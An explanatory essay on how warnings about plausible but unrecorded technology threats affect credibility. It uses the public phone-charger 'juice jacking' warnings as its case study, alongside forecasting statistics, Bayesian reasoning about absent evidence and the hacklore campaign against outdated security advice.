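# What warnings about plausible but unrecorded technological threats cost in credibility

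## What counts as an undocumented threat, and what is a credibility cost?

On 6 April 2023 the Denver office of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned travellers on Twitter to avoid free phone-charging stations, saying that "bad actors" had found ways to load malware onto devices through public USB ports. The office told CBS News that no specific incident had prompted the post (*FBI office warns against using public phone charging stations*). A researcher who had demonstrated the attack at a hacker convention in 2011 told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that he knew of no public account of a rigged charger outside such tests.

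The post was a warning about an undocumented threat, meaning a harm that somebody has shown or argued to be possible but that has no or almost no verified cases outside tests. At the convention, the researcher and his colleagues carried out a demonstration, which is a test showing that an attack or failure can be produced. A documented incident is a verified case of the harm, or of a serious attempt at it, that nobody staged. The warnings about the Y2K computer bug before 2000, and many early warnings about the misuse of AI, also began with reasons to expect trouble and few cases to point to. If the trouble then fails to appear, people may think less of the warner, or doubt or ignore the next warning. This loss is the credibility cost, which commentators often assert but researchers have seldom measured for technological warnings. Much of what they have measured comes from weather forecasting.

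### From conceivable to common

Evidence for a threat comes in degrees, and five levels are enough to sort most warnings. The charger is a convenient example because the sentences in the right-hand column sound so alike.

| Rung | What is known | What a warner could then truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Someone has described how the harm could come about | A criminal could rig a public charger |
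| Demonstrated | Researchers have produced it in a test | Researchers have rigged one |
| Attempted | Unverified reports describe a try outside a test | Travellers have reported rigged chargers |
| Documented | Someone has verified a case, or a serious attempt | Police have found a rigged charger at an airport |
| Common | Verified cases are frequent enough to concern an ordinary person | Rigged chargers rob travellers every week |

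The public evidence in 2023 supported the first two sentences. The FBI's wording, "Bad actors have figured out ways to use public USB ports", is defensible as a statement about what is feasible, but many readers will take it as a report of something criminals are doing. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reached roughly the same conclusion, that the attack is technically possible but nobody has presented evidence that it is widespread. A warner can avoid the problem by saying how far the evidence goes. In a passage that appears in NTD's *Why You Should Think Twice Before Charging Your Phone at Airport Kiosks*, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, describes the attack as a proof of concept and adds that it knows of no confirmed instance.

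Computer security has formal versions of this ladder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used, and CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives the test for entry. A flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Working attack code, research and scanning for vulnerable machines are not enough. A failed attack counts, even one against a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to attract intruders), because the attacker meant it to succeed.

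CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* sets out a second scale with three values: unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked. A flaw is rated "attacked" if someone has reported an attack or if tools that make the attack easy are available. KrebsOnSecurity describes a $180 cable, made for professional security testers, that looks like an ordinary charging lead and lets a remote operator run commands on the device. Both scales were built to rate individual software flaws, not phone chargers, but by analogy the sale of that cable would be enough for CERT/CC's top value and would not count under CISA's test. Earlier versions of the CERT/CC scale called the lowest value "unproven" and applied it where no attack code existed or the method was entirely theoretical, whereas the current label, "unreported", covers only what the assessor knows.

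Most software flaws are never seen in use by attackers, and few of those that are become common. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite a study in which 5% of published flaws had been seen in use. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on attacks, counted attack code for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. (Much of the code written by AI tools did not work or was fake, so even a claim that an attack has been demonstrated needs checking.) *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm Kenna that only 6% of the flaws attackers use ever affect more than one organisation in a hundred. Multiplying 5% by 6% suggests that about three published flaws in a thousand become common. This estimate is rough, because the two percentages may not come from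 the same set of flaws. It also says little about other kinds of threat, because software companies repair many flaws before anyone attacks them. Still, anyone who warns that an attack is happening to people because researchers have demonstrated it is assuming a step that most software flaws never take.

### The warning table and its two ratios

Forecasters score warnings with a table of four cells.

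| | Harm occurs | Harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning issued | Missed event | Correct silence |

A false alarm here is any warning after which the harm does not occur, however reasonable the warning was. Two ratios summarise the table:

False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

Probability of detection = hits / (hits + missed events)

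Suppose an agency considers 200 possible threats over ten years. It warns about 20 of them, and harm follows in 5 cases. It stays silent about the other 180, of which 3 do harm. The agency has 5 hits, 15 false alarms, 3 missed events and 177 correct silences. Its false alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%, and its probability of detection is 5/8, or about 63%.

A false alarm ratio of 75% is close to normal for tornado warnings, even though it sounds like incompetence. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives 74% as the figure for US tornado warnings over the preceding five years. The agency could lower its ratio by issuing fewer warnings. If it withheld its ten weakest, including two that were hits, the ratio would fall only to 70%, while the probability of detection would drop to 38%.

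People often confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate. The rate divides false alarms by all the occasions on which no harm occurred, as EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* explains for trainee forecasters. For the imaginary agency, the rate is 15/192, or about 8%. A critic and a press officer could each cite a correct figure and give very different impressions of the agency.

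The table works for tornadoes because a tornado warning specifies an area and a period, and the US National Weather Service counts it as a false alarm if no funnel touches down in that area during that period. The FBI post specified neither, so there was no date by which anyone could call it a false alarm. Phone infections are also harder to detect, because a tornado that strikes a town leaves wreckage, while the owner of an infected phone may never notice the infection or may not know where it came from. Mell and Spring make a general distinction between software flaws that attackers have exploited and flaws that someone has observed them exploiting, and only the second group can be counted.

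The biggest difference, though, is that with many technological threats, responding to the warning changes whether the event happens. Repairing a software flaw stops the attack, whereas sheltering from a tornado does not stop the tornado. The table has no cell for events prevented by the response to a warning.

### Four readings of a non-event

If nothing happens after a warning, the threat may never have been real. The warner may have misread the evidence, or the demonstration may have worked only under laboratory conditions.

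It may instead have been an averted threat, a real danger that did not materialise because people acted on the warning. Such cases give rise to the preparedness paradox, in which better prevention leaves less evidence that it was needed. Arguments over Y2K are largely about this problem. The table lists averted threats as false alarms. If 5 of the imaginary agency's 15 false alarms were threats that its warnings had averted, a generous scorer could count them as hits, which would lower the false alarm ratio from 75% to 50%. The scorer cannot tell from the raw counts whether to do so.

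Or the harm is still to come. Attackers may not yet have a reason to bother, or the tools may still be too expensive.

The remaining possibility is that the threat was real but unlikely to do harm from the start. A warner is perfectly calibrated if events occur as often as the warner's stated probabilities imply. If such a warner gives each of twenty threats a 10% chance of doing harm, on average two will do harm and eighteen will not. The false alarm ratio is then 90%, even though the warner has made no mistake. Anyone who marks the warner down for the eighteen is showing outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time.

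These readings call for quite different judgements of the warner, and outsiders often cannot tell which reading applies. Good data does not always resolve this, as a case from 2026 shows. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws with AI, and warned that the same ability could let attackers hijack systems or steal data. In VulnCheck's report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) later examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

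The low count may mean that flaws found by AI are no more dangerous than others. Defenders may also have fixed them in time because AI found them first, a benefit that Garrity describes. A low count was likely in any case, because attackers use so few flaws. The count was also early. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones in those six months, the median delay after publication was 80 days, and by the end of June a flaw published in May had been public for less time than that. Garrity concludes that the danger had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", and also that evidence of attacks often surfaces long after publication. Both statements are fair. The first describes the level of evidence reached by mid-2026 and leaves open which of the four readings is right.

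### Three measures of a credibility cost

"Losing credibility" can mean at least three things, and researchers have to measure each differently. People may rate the warning agency as less honest or competent in surveys, they may be less likely to believe the next warning, or they may be less likely to act on it. A drop in belief or action caused by earlier false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect.

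Trust, belief and action can change separately within one person. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported from Carnation, a town in Washington State where a dam-failure siren had repeatedly gone off without cause. One resident said that another alarm would probably still have made her panic, but that she would have waited to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. She no longer trusted the siren and would have acted late, but part of her still believed it. This is one person's account of how she would have reacted to a hypothetical alarm.

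Trainor and colleagues found a similar split in a larger sample. They conducted 804 telephone interviews, each within a month of one of 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010. They compared the official false alarm ratio in each county with how frequent residents thought false alarms were and what residents had done after the latest warning. Nearly 65% rated the frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio in most areas was above 50%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the official ratio did not predict residents' estimates, but where it was higher, fewer people took shelter or any other precaution. A survey of opinions alone would have suggested that false alarms did forecasters no harm. The response rate was only 11%, the design cannot prove cause, and the researchers asked for caution, but the result is a good reason not to use one measure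 as a substitute for another.

Another weakness of measuring opinion is that cause and effect can be hard to separate. In the same interviews, people who trusted their local weather providers more also thought false alarms were rarer. False alarms may wear down trust, or trust may lead people to overlook false alarms, and one round of interviews cannot show which. Experiments can do better because the experimenter controls what participants experience. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. This measures action directly, but the stakes are far lower than in a real emergency.

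### Honest warnings and Aesop's boy

The cry-wolf effect is named after Aesop's fable, which is a poor model for most of the warnings at issue. The boy repeatedly raised the alarm when he knew there was no wolf, so the villagers were right to conclude that his shouting was not evidence of one. If an agency warns in good faith of an event that has a 10% chance of happening, and the event does not happen, people do not have the same reason to stop listening.

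Many people who hear warnings seem to make the distinction, but they disagree about which kind a typical false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, about 41% described a justified warning of something that then failed to develop, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, with explanations ranging from an honest mistake by a storm spotter to "they lied to us". The same event can therefore lead some people to think that forecasting is hard and others to think that officials make things up.

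Explaining a false alarm seems to help. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, but that this does not extend to repeated false alarms. Often no explanation comes. When Trainor and colleagues wrote, the National Weather Service had no way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why. A warner who believes in the threat but describes it one rung too high falls between the honest forecaster and the boy who cried wolf. Such a warner has not lied, but any explanation afterwards will have to account for the wording as well as the missing harm.

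## What does the absence of recorded cases show?

A warner with no cases to cite can say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, said this in June 2002 about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The saying is logically correct, because failing to find something does not prove that it isn't there, but if somebody has looked, it is usually wrong as advice about how much to believe. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If a visiting bear would probably leave tracks, clean snow makes a visit less likely, though it does not rule one out.

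How much a missing record lowers the probability of an event depends on how likely the event was to leave one. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) describes cases near both extremes. In the early 1930s an archaeologist dug at Et-Tell, which scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai, and found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many scholars concluded that the battle in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger dig thirty years later confirmed the gap. The inference was strong because people who live in a town leave broken pots behind. The coelacanth, a fish, vanishes from the fossil record 66 million years ago, and scientists thought it was extinct until somebody found a live one in the 20th century. The gap was weak evidence of extinction because fossils are rare.

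### How far silence should lower belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after a new observation, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks the records, that attackers are regularly using some method. Let d be the probability that regular use would by now have left at least one verified case. If nobody ever verifies a case that did not happen, then:

Probability of regular use, given no case = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

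Suppose p is 50%, and the attack has been available for a decade, long enough that regular use would have left a verified case 90% of the time. With no case on record, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Now suppose the attack has been available for only six months, and regular use would have left a case only 20% of the time. The probability falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The lack of recorded cases is therefore strong evidence against regular use after a decade but only weak evidence after six months.

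The starting belief matters too. Someone who began at 90% should still be at about 47% after the decade without a recorded case. Two people can therefore agree about the records, reason correctly and still disagree about the threat.

The value of d is a guess in most real cases, but it is easier to guess in parts. If each incident has a probability q of becoming a verified case, and N incidents have occurred, then d = 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 1%, d reaches 90% after about 230 incidents but only 20% after 22. The absence of recorded cases is therefore much better evidence against a widespread attack than against an occasional one. The formula assumes that incidents come to light independently. If the attack leaves no trace that current tools can detect, q is close to zero for every incident, and even thousands of them would produce no record.

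### The rule of three

A simpler calculation works if the clean record comes from a known number of checks. Suppose inspectors take apart n devices and find none that criminals have rigged. If a fraction p of all such devices were rigged, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n independent observations. For 300 clean devices, it is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths.

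The bound is a worst case and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, which has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent causes them in 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. Winkler and colleagues started instead from the old agent's record, with some allowance for the new one being riskier, and estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022%. Their answer depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the data contain no events that could correct it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) as a single estimate, which gives about 0.13% for the 300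 devices.

Both formulas need a value for n, which Quigley and colleagues define as the number of opportunities or exposures to the risk. Most undocumented threats have no such number. Twelve years passed between the 2011 demonstration of a rigged phone charger and the FBI's warning, but the rule gives no bound unless someone knows how many chargers experts have examined. The bound also depends on how well and where inspectors look. If they recognise a rigged device only half the time, 300 clean results count as only 150, and the bound doubles to 2%. If they check airports while criminals work in bus stations, the bound applies only to airports.

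### Why a real threat may leave no record

Wallach quotes the historian David Henige on the steps needed for a past event to be known. Somebody has to witness and record it, the record has to survive, and somebody else has to find and understand it. An attack on computers can stay unknown if any of these steps fails, and a workable attack may also, for other reasons, do no harm in the first place.

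| Reason for the silence | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attackers have cheaper methods | The attack costs more than its rivals, and appears once defenders block them |
| Victims do not notice | Experts find infections in a random sample of devices whose owners suspect nothing |
| Victims stay silent | Confidential surveys or insurance claims contain cases that public reports lack |
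| Defences work | Logs show blocked attempts, and targets without the defence suffer more |
| The capability is new | Cases begin to appear after the delay that was usual for similar attacks |

If no cases are recorded because attackers have easier methods, the record is accurate for now, but attackers may start using the technology when those methods stop working. If cases are missing because victims do not notice or report them, people are already being harmed. Organisations in particular may keep quiet. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in security*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam, argues that companies will not automatically share information about the state of their security unless the law requires it.

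Working defences are the hardest explanation to confirm. Attackers may give up on a method once most targets are protected, which spares the unprotected ones too, so comparing the two groups would show no difference even though the defences prevented the attacks. Records of failed attempts are better evidence, which is one advantage of CISA's practice of counting failed attacks. A few months without a recorded case is no reassurance about a new capability, because cases can take that long to be recorded, as they did for many of the software flaws that VulnCheck tracked.

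All five explanations predict the same empty record, so the record can't help us choose between them. Anyone whose warning relies on one of them needs separate evidence for it. Stephens points out that clean snow at the cabin is no evidence either way if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. But the owner has to know about the friend. Someone who invents such a friend whenever the snow is clean will go on believing in the bear whatever the snow shows.

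### Herley's argument about precautions

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could ever show the precaution to be unnecessary. If he is right, investigators could look for all of this evidence, find nothing, and still not have shown that people can stop taking the precaution.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls a system secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no period without a successful attack shows that it is secure, because one may still come. Observation therefore cannot refute the claim that some precaution is necessary for security, since a critic would have to show that a system without the precaution is secure. Herley mentions that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument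 this does not refute the advice to choose a longer one.

A more modest claim, that the precaution improves security, looks easier to test. Researchers could compare people who take it with people who don't. But if they find no difference, a defender of the precaution could explain this in several ways. The precaution may be a backup, like a ship's lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. Any of these explanations may be true, but if the defender will accept no result as evidence against the precaution, the claim can't be tested.

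Weakening a warning from "will" to "can" does not help either. Anything the precaution does not make impossible can happen, so "a bad outcome can occur" is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to choose one precaution over another.

Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate, because a new or merely speculative attack is enough to justify adding a precaution, while no observation can justify removing one. Dekker sees the same pattern in the cybersecurity framework of the US standards institute NIST, which by his count has grown from 400 controls to about 1,200. This growth only weakly supports Herley's argument, since the systems that need protecting have also become larger and more complex. The burden on ordinary users is clearer. Herley cites a calculation that someone who used a different strong password for each of 100 accounts, as advised, would have to remember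 as much random information as there is in the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

A warning usually contains two claims, each with its own test. The first is that the attack is possible, which a demonstration can settle. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security claims evolve through counterexamples, and a working attack is a counterexample to the claim that a device is safe. The second is about how often the attack happens, which takes data to test. If someone warns that at least one in a hundred devices of some type is rigged this year, inspecting 300 randomly chosen devices and finding none rigged is strong evidence against the claim. Herley allows for such tests. He accepts that a claim about a precaution becomes testable once the person making it states the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference, provided that those conditions are not as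 elastic as "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

His argument is also about refutation, but a probability can fall a long way without reaching zero. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that textbook examples of arguing from missing evidence are weak rather than unsound. A fall from 50% to 9% doesn't refute a claim, but it may well change a decision. People also don't have to prove a precaution useless before dropping it. If at most 1% of devices are rigged and using a rigged one costs its victim $20 on average, avoiding the devices is worth at most 20 cents a use.

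Spring, Moore and Pym give a further reason not to make refutation the only standard in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017). They argue that many complaints that security research is unscientific rest on a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They recommend structured observation instead, with researchers evaluating explanations in many ways.

These replies answer the objection only where someone is collecting the data. Dekker points out that security managers have little information about how many incidents occur or how much damage they do. When a threat is known only from demonstrations, a warner can therefore prove that the attack is possible, but nobody can check what the warning implies about how often the attack happens. Herley's ratchet then works much as he describes.

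### When the technology changes

The calculations so far assume that the past is representative of the future. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) emphasises that every security claim has a lifetime, because it holds only for a given system and attack model. The same is true of the claim that nobody is using an attack.

In the first example, a decade without a recorded case lowered the probability that the attack was in regular use to 9%. Suppose a cheap tool now goes on sale that lets untrained people carry out the attack, as AI systems may do for some attacks. The decade without a case was evidence about the attack before this tool was available. If there is a 30% chance that the tool brings the attack into regular use where it was not already, the probability of regular use rises to about 36%, although nobody has recorded a case. Another six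 months without a recorded case would lower it only to about 31%, assuming a 20% chance that regular use would have left a record in that time.

The old record is still useful. When a new contrast agent arrived, Winkler and colleagues used what doctors knew about the old one as a starting estimate and allowed for the possibility that the new agent was several times as dangerous. A security analyst can do the same with an attack that has become cheaper, but should also allow for changes that help the defence, such as a software update that fixes the vulnerability.

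Some part of the technology is always changing, so a warner could use this argument to dismiss any absence of recorded cases. To use it fairly, the warner has to say which reason for the earlier absence no longer applies and by when cases should appear. The reason might be that the attack used to need an expert and now does not. Suppose that, if the threat in the example is real, two more years of regular use would produce a verified case 80% of the time. If those years pass without one, the probability that the threat is real falls from 31% to about 8%, roughly where it stood before the tool went on sale.

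## What happened when officials warned about public phone chargers?

US officials have repeatedly warned travellers about rigged phone chargers since 2019, but nobody has published a verified case. *Is it actually safe to charge your iPhone at airport USB ports?* (Evans, 2026) concluded in November that a random port is probably fine, though the risk is not zero. On 5 December, *Is It Time To Rethink Using Public Airport USB Charging Ports?* (Johnson, 2026) called the attack a myth, citing the security company ESET's statement that "no real-world attack has ever been documented".

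The attack, which security writers call juice jacking, is possible because a USB cable has wires for data as well as power. An ordinary charger needs only the power wires, but a rigged one has a small computer hidden behind the socket. When a traveller plugs in a phone, the computer tries to open a data connection, as a laptop would. If the phone accepts the connection, the computer can copy files or install malicious software.

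Many phones used to allow data transfer over a charging cable without asking their owners. Current phones charge by default and show a prompt before they share any data, according to AARP's *The FBI Is Warning About ‘Juice Jacking.’ Are Public Charging Stations Safe?* The attack should therefore fail unless the owner taps "trust" or "allow". Travellers who plug their own adapter into an electrical outlet, or who use a cable without data wires, do not have to rely on the prompt.

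### The demonstrations of 2011 and 2013

In August 2011 Brian Markus and two fellow researchers set up a free charging kiosk at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. KrebsOnSecurity (2011) reported that at least 360 people plugged in their phones over three and a half days, although visitors to the convention are warned against using even the local cash machines. The kiosk took no data, but its screen turned red and displayed a warning not to trust public kiosks. One visitor had said he was safe because he had switched off data transfer, but his phone went into transfer mode anyway. Another said his boss had responded by banning staff from using public kiosks on business trips. The term "juice jacking" comes from the article's headline. In the comments, one reader asked, "Has this ever been seen in the wild?"

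Two years later a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology carried out the attack in full. *Mactans*, by Lau, Jang and colleagues, described a charger that installed software of their choice on then-current iPhones without any action by the owner. In less than a minute, it installed a copy of the Facebook app with malicious code inside, according to Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking* (2025). The researchers had told Apple in advance, and Scientific American's *Hackers Crack the iPhone, and AntiVirus Software Won’t Help* reported at the time that, by their account, this prompted the company to add a notification to the next version of its operating system. Google also added a prompt to Android.

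If something did prevent a wave of attacks through rigged chargers, it was most likely the prompt, which phone makers introduced years before the official warnings of 2019. The credit would then belong to the researchers and the manufacturers. Officials would deserve some of it only if their warnings led large numbers of travellers to avoid public ports, and nobody seems to have counted how many did.

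### How "security researchers" became "bad actors"

On 8 November 2019 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office advised travellers to avoid public USB charging stations because they "may contain dangerous malware". The FCC published its own advisory before Thanksgiving that year. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the FCC's only source was the District Attorney's notice, which named neither a software flaw nor an actual attack. The FCC later removed its reference to the notice, which made its page look like an original source.

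The FBI's Portland office followed with its own warning in November 2020. The text, which Lerten published for a local broadcaster in *Oregon FBI's Tech Tuesday*, credits "our friends at the FCC" with a sentence that matches the Los Angeles notice almost word for word. The FBI's Denver office also relied on the FCC for the warning it posted on 6 April 2023, as the FBI later confirmed. After the press picked up that post, the FCC updated its page and on 11 April issued a new warning that linked to the page, so each agency was now reacting to the other. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checks, posted a warning on Facebook on 5 March 2025. It wrote "we've been told that's called" juice jacking, but didn't say who had told it.

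The wording changed along the way.

| Date | Writer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ZDNet, a technology news site | "security researchers figured out they could abuse USB connections" |
| November 2020 | FBI Portland | "bad actors figured out they could abuse USB connections" |
| April 2023 | FBI Denver | "Bad actors have figured out ways to use public USB ports" |
| March 2025 | TSA | "Hackers can install malware at USB ports" |

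Snopes' *Is ‘Juice-Jacking’ via Public USB Ports a Real Security Threat?* (2019) quotes the ZDNet passage at length. The Portland release contains the sentence just before the one in the table unchanged, so whoever wrote the release almost certainly had ZDNet's article or a copy of it. Replacing "security researchers" with "bad actors" made a true report of a demonstration read like a report of crime. The change may have been careless, since many people use "hacker" for both groups, but no new evidence supported it. The FBI's Denver office used much the same words more than two years later.

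As far as the public record shows, the FCC and two FBI offices were repeating the prosecutor's notice, which contained no cases, so their warnings added no evidence of a threat. A traveller who had heard all four warnings might reasonably have thought that four bodies had looked into the matter independently, which would have been good evidence.

### What the agencies said when reporters asked for cases

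The Los Angeles prosecutor's office told the news site TechCrunch that it had "no cases" on record. A spokesperson said there were known cases on the East Coast but could not say where, and described the notice as part of "an ongoing fraud education campaign". *Use Caution with Public USB Stations*, a notice from the Texas hospital group Houston Methodist, repeated the East Coast claim as fact, saying the Los Angeles warning came after reports of cases there.

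A year later KGW (2020), a Portland television station, reported that there were still no real documented cases. The local FBI spokeswoman, Beth Anne Steele, told viewers that a guest who had stayed in their hotel room three weeks earlier might have tampered with the socket, and that "you just don't know". That is true of every hotel room, and Herley argues that no observation can refute this kind of claim.

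In a 2023 reply to Snopes, reprinted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the FBI called the Denver message a "standard PSA-type post", a routine public service announcement. It told AARP that the post was a general reminder to stay safe while travelling. An FCC official said that the agency had seen no rise in complaints about juice jacking, which does not mean it had received none. The FCC later said that it knew of no confirmed instance, NTD reported. The authority that runs Washington's two main airports told AARP that it had received no reports of malware in its USB ports.

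Reporters also requested the agencies' records but received little. Uchill (2019), in *Juice Jacking (Los Angeles County District Attorney)*, asked the prosecutor for any documents from that year on incidents, statistics or concerns, and the office replied that it had none. This fits its admission that it knew of no cases, but the notice itself describes a concern, so the search may not have been thorough. Uchill (2019), in *Juice Jacking (Federal Communications Commission)*, sent the FCC the same request on the same day and received a single record. Riley, in *Juice Jacking Emails*, asked the FBI's Denver office for one employee's emails on the subject from the first months of 2023. The office found none, but a search of one mailbox doesn't show what the rest of the office knew.

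With no cases to report, some journalists cited figures on related problems, which did not measure the risk from airport chargers. Barr (2023), in *FBI warns against using public USB charging ports*, noted that officials had given no statistics and then cited the $10.3 billion Americans had lost to internet scams of all kinds in the previous year. CBS News quoted an industry report on threats that spread through USB devices in general.

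### ChoiceJacking

The prompts worked for about a decade. *ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had found a new USB attack of comparable impact since phone makers introduced the prompts, and describes one that the team, from Graz University of Technology in Austria, then found.

A prompt protects a phone's owner only if the owner is the one who answers it. The researchers showed that a charger could send taps or keystrokes to a phone while also opening a data connection, which phone makers had assumed was impossible. Their charger, which was cheap to build, requested access to the phone's data and then approved the request itself. It gained access to pictures, documents or app data on every device they tested. The devices, 11 according to Communications of the ACM, came from eight manufacturers, including the six largest by market share.

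Most of the attacks needed an unlocked phone, but people often use their phones while charging them. Heise's *ChoiceJacking* reports that in tests the prompt was visible for about 0.07 seconds, and that the charger could track the phone's power use to pick a moment when the owner was probably not looking. The researchers also extracted files from locked phones made by two of the manufacturers. Chris Wysopal, a security executive who had criticised the FBI's post in 2023, had told AARP that locking a phone made such attacks "pretty much impossible". He was about right for most phones, but critics of the warnings had also relied on a defence that nobody had tested thoroughly enough.

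The researchers reported the flaws privately before publishing. All but one of the manufacturers acknowledged them and began work on fixes. Apple's iOS 18.4 requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan before a USB device can exchange data. Google had fixed only some of the flaws in Android 15 when Heise reported in 2025, and phones without the update remained open to attack. Draschbacher told Heise that the delay was probably because the flaws lie in how phones decide which USB devices to trust, so fixing them makes phones less convenient to use.

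ChoiceJacking shows that the attack described in the FBI's post was more feasible in 2023 than the critics believed, but it does not vindicate the warnings. It is another demonstration, the same kind of evidence that existed in 2013, on newer phones. Nothing suggests that the Denver office knew the attack was more feasible. Its post relied on an FCC page that dated back to 2019, and it would be outcome bias to credit the office for a flaw that researchers published in 2025.

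An attack that works in a laboratory may still be a poor choice for a criminal. Ashley Allen, a security engineer, told Communications of the ACM that the researchers had not tested with real users whether the charger's timing would escape notice. Allen also expected that someone would soon discover a widely deployed version. A government pursuing a particular person might use the attack, but spyware that infects a phone from a distance is easier. Markus, who built the 2011 kiosk, is more worried that attackers will use malicious chargers. He told KrebsOnSecurity in 2023 that the risk might be higher than a decade earlier, because the parts had become small and cheap enough for far more people to use.

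### The campaign against "hacklore"

On 24 November 2025 a group of current and former security chiefs published *An Open Letter* (2025), asking employers, journalists and policymakers to retire familiar security advice, such as never charging from a public USB port, never scanning a QR code and regularly deleting cookies. Bob Lord, a former security official at Yahoo and adviser at CISA, organised the letter and called such advice "hacklore". More than 80 professionals signed, including Jen Easterly, Lord's former boss at CISA, according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. The signatories think people would do better to keep software up to date, use a password manager and turn on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

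The letter covers everyday users and small businesses, but not high-risk people. People often drop that distinction when they repeat advice. The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026) describes how PC World took a report that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wrote for senior officials, journalists and dissidents, and applied it to ordinary readers. A dissident may have good reason to avoid airport chargers. Lord also finds it odd that the TSA, which decides what may enter the secure part of an airport, told travellers to protect themselves from the equipment there.

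The argument for dropping harmless but useless advice is that people can absorb only so much. Lord told CyberScoop that neither security staff nor the public have unlimited bandwidth, and research partly supports him. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles and colleagues collected 374 distinct pieces of advice and asked security experts to assess them. The experts considered 89% of them effective and placed 118 among the five most important things for users to do, which gives users little help in deciding what to do first.

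The study shows that there is far too much advice and that experts are bad at ranking it. It does not show that the charger warning crowds out better advice, which the campaign asserts without data. Testing that would mean giving one group a list of good advice and another the same list plus the charger warning, then checking whether fewer people in the second group turned on multifactor authentication. The FBI clearly had better-documented threats to warn about. AARP cites the bureau's estimate that card skimming, in which thieves fit hidden readers to cash machines and petrol pumps, costs consumers and banks more than $1 billion a year.

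The letter has drawn few public objections. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025), Lord wrote that he had expected more resistance. In *Stop Hacklore*, a forum thread started by zdw, one commenter compared the letter to scrapping workplace diversity programmes on the grounds that discrimination was over. The commenter was presumably appealing to the preparedness paradox, which is a fair worry about security advice in general but less convincing for chargers. The main protection is the phone's software, which stays in place when the advice goes, and 360 people plugged in at a hacker convention even before that protection existed.

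Another commenter in the same thread, who agreed with the letter, described a former employer whose staff had to manage 8 to 12 passwords, some expiring every 30 days. The commenter said every employee kept most or all of them on a note stuck to the laptop. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how well-meant advice can do harm even when it doesn't displace other advice.

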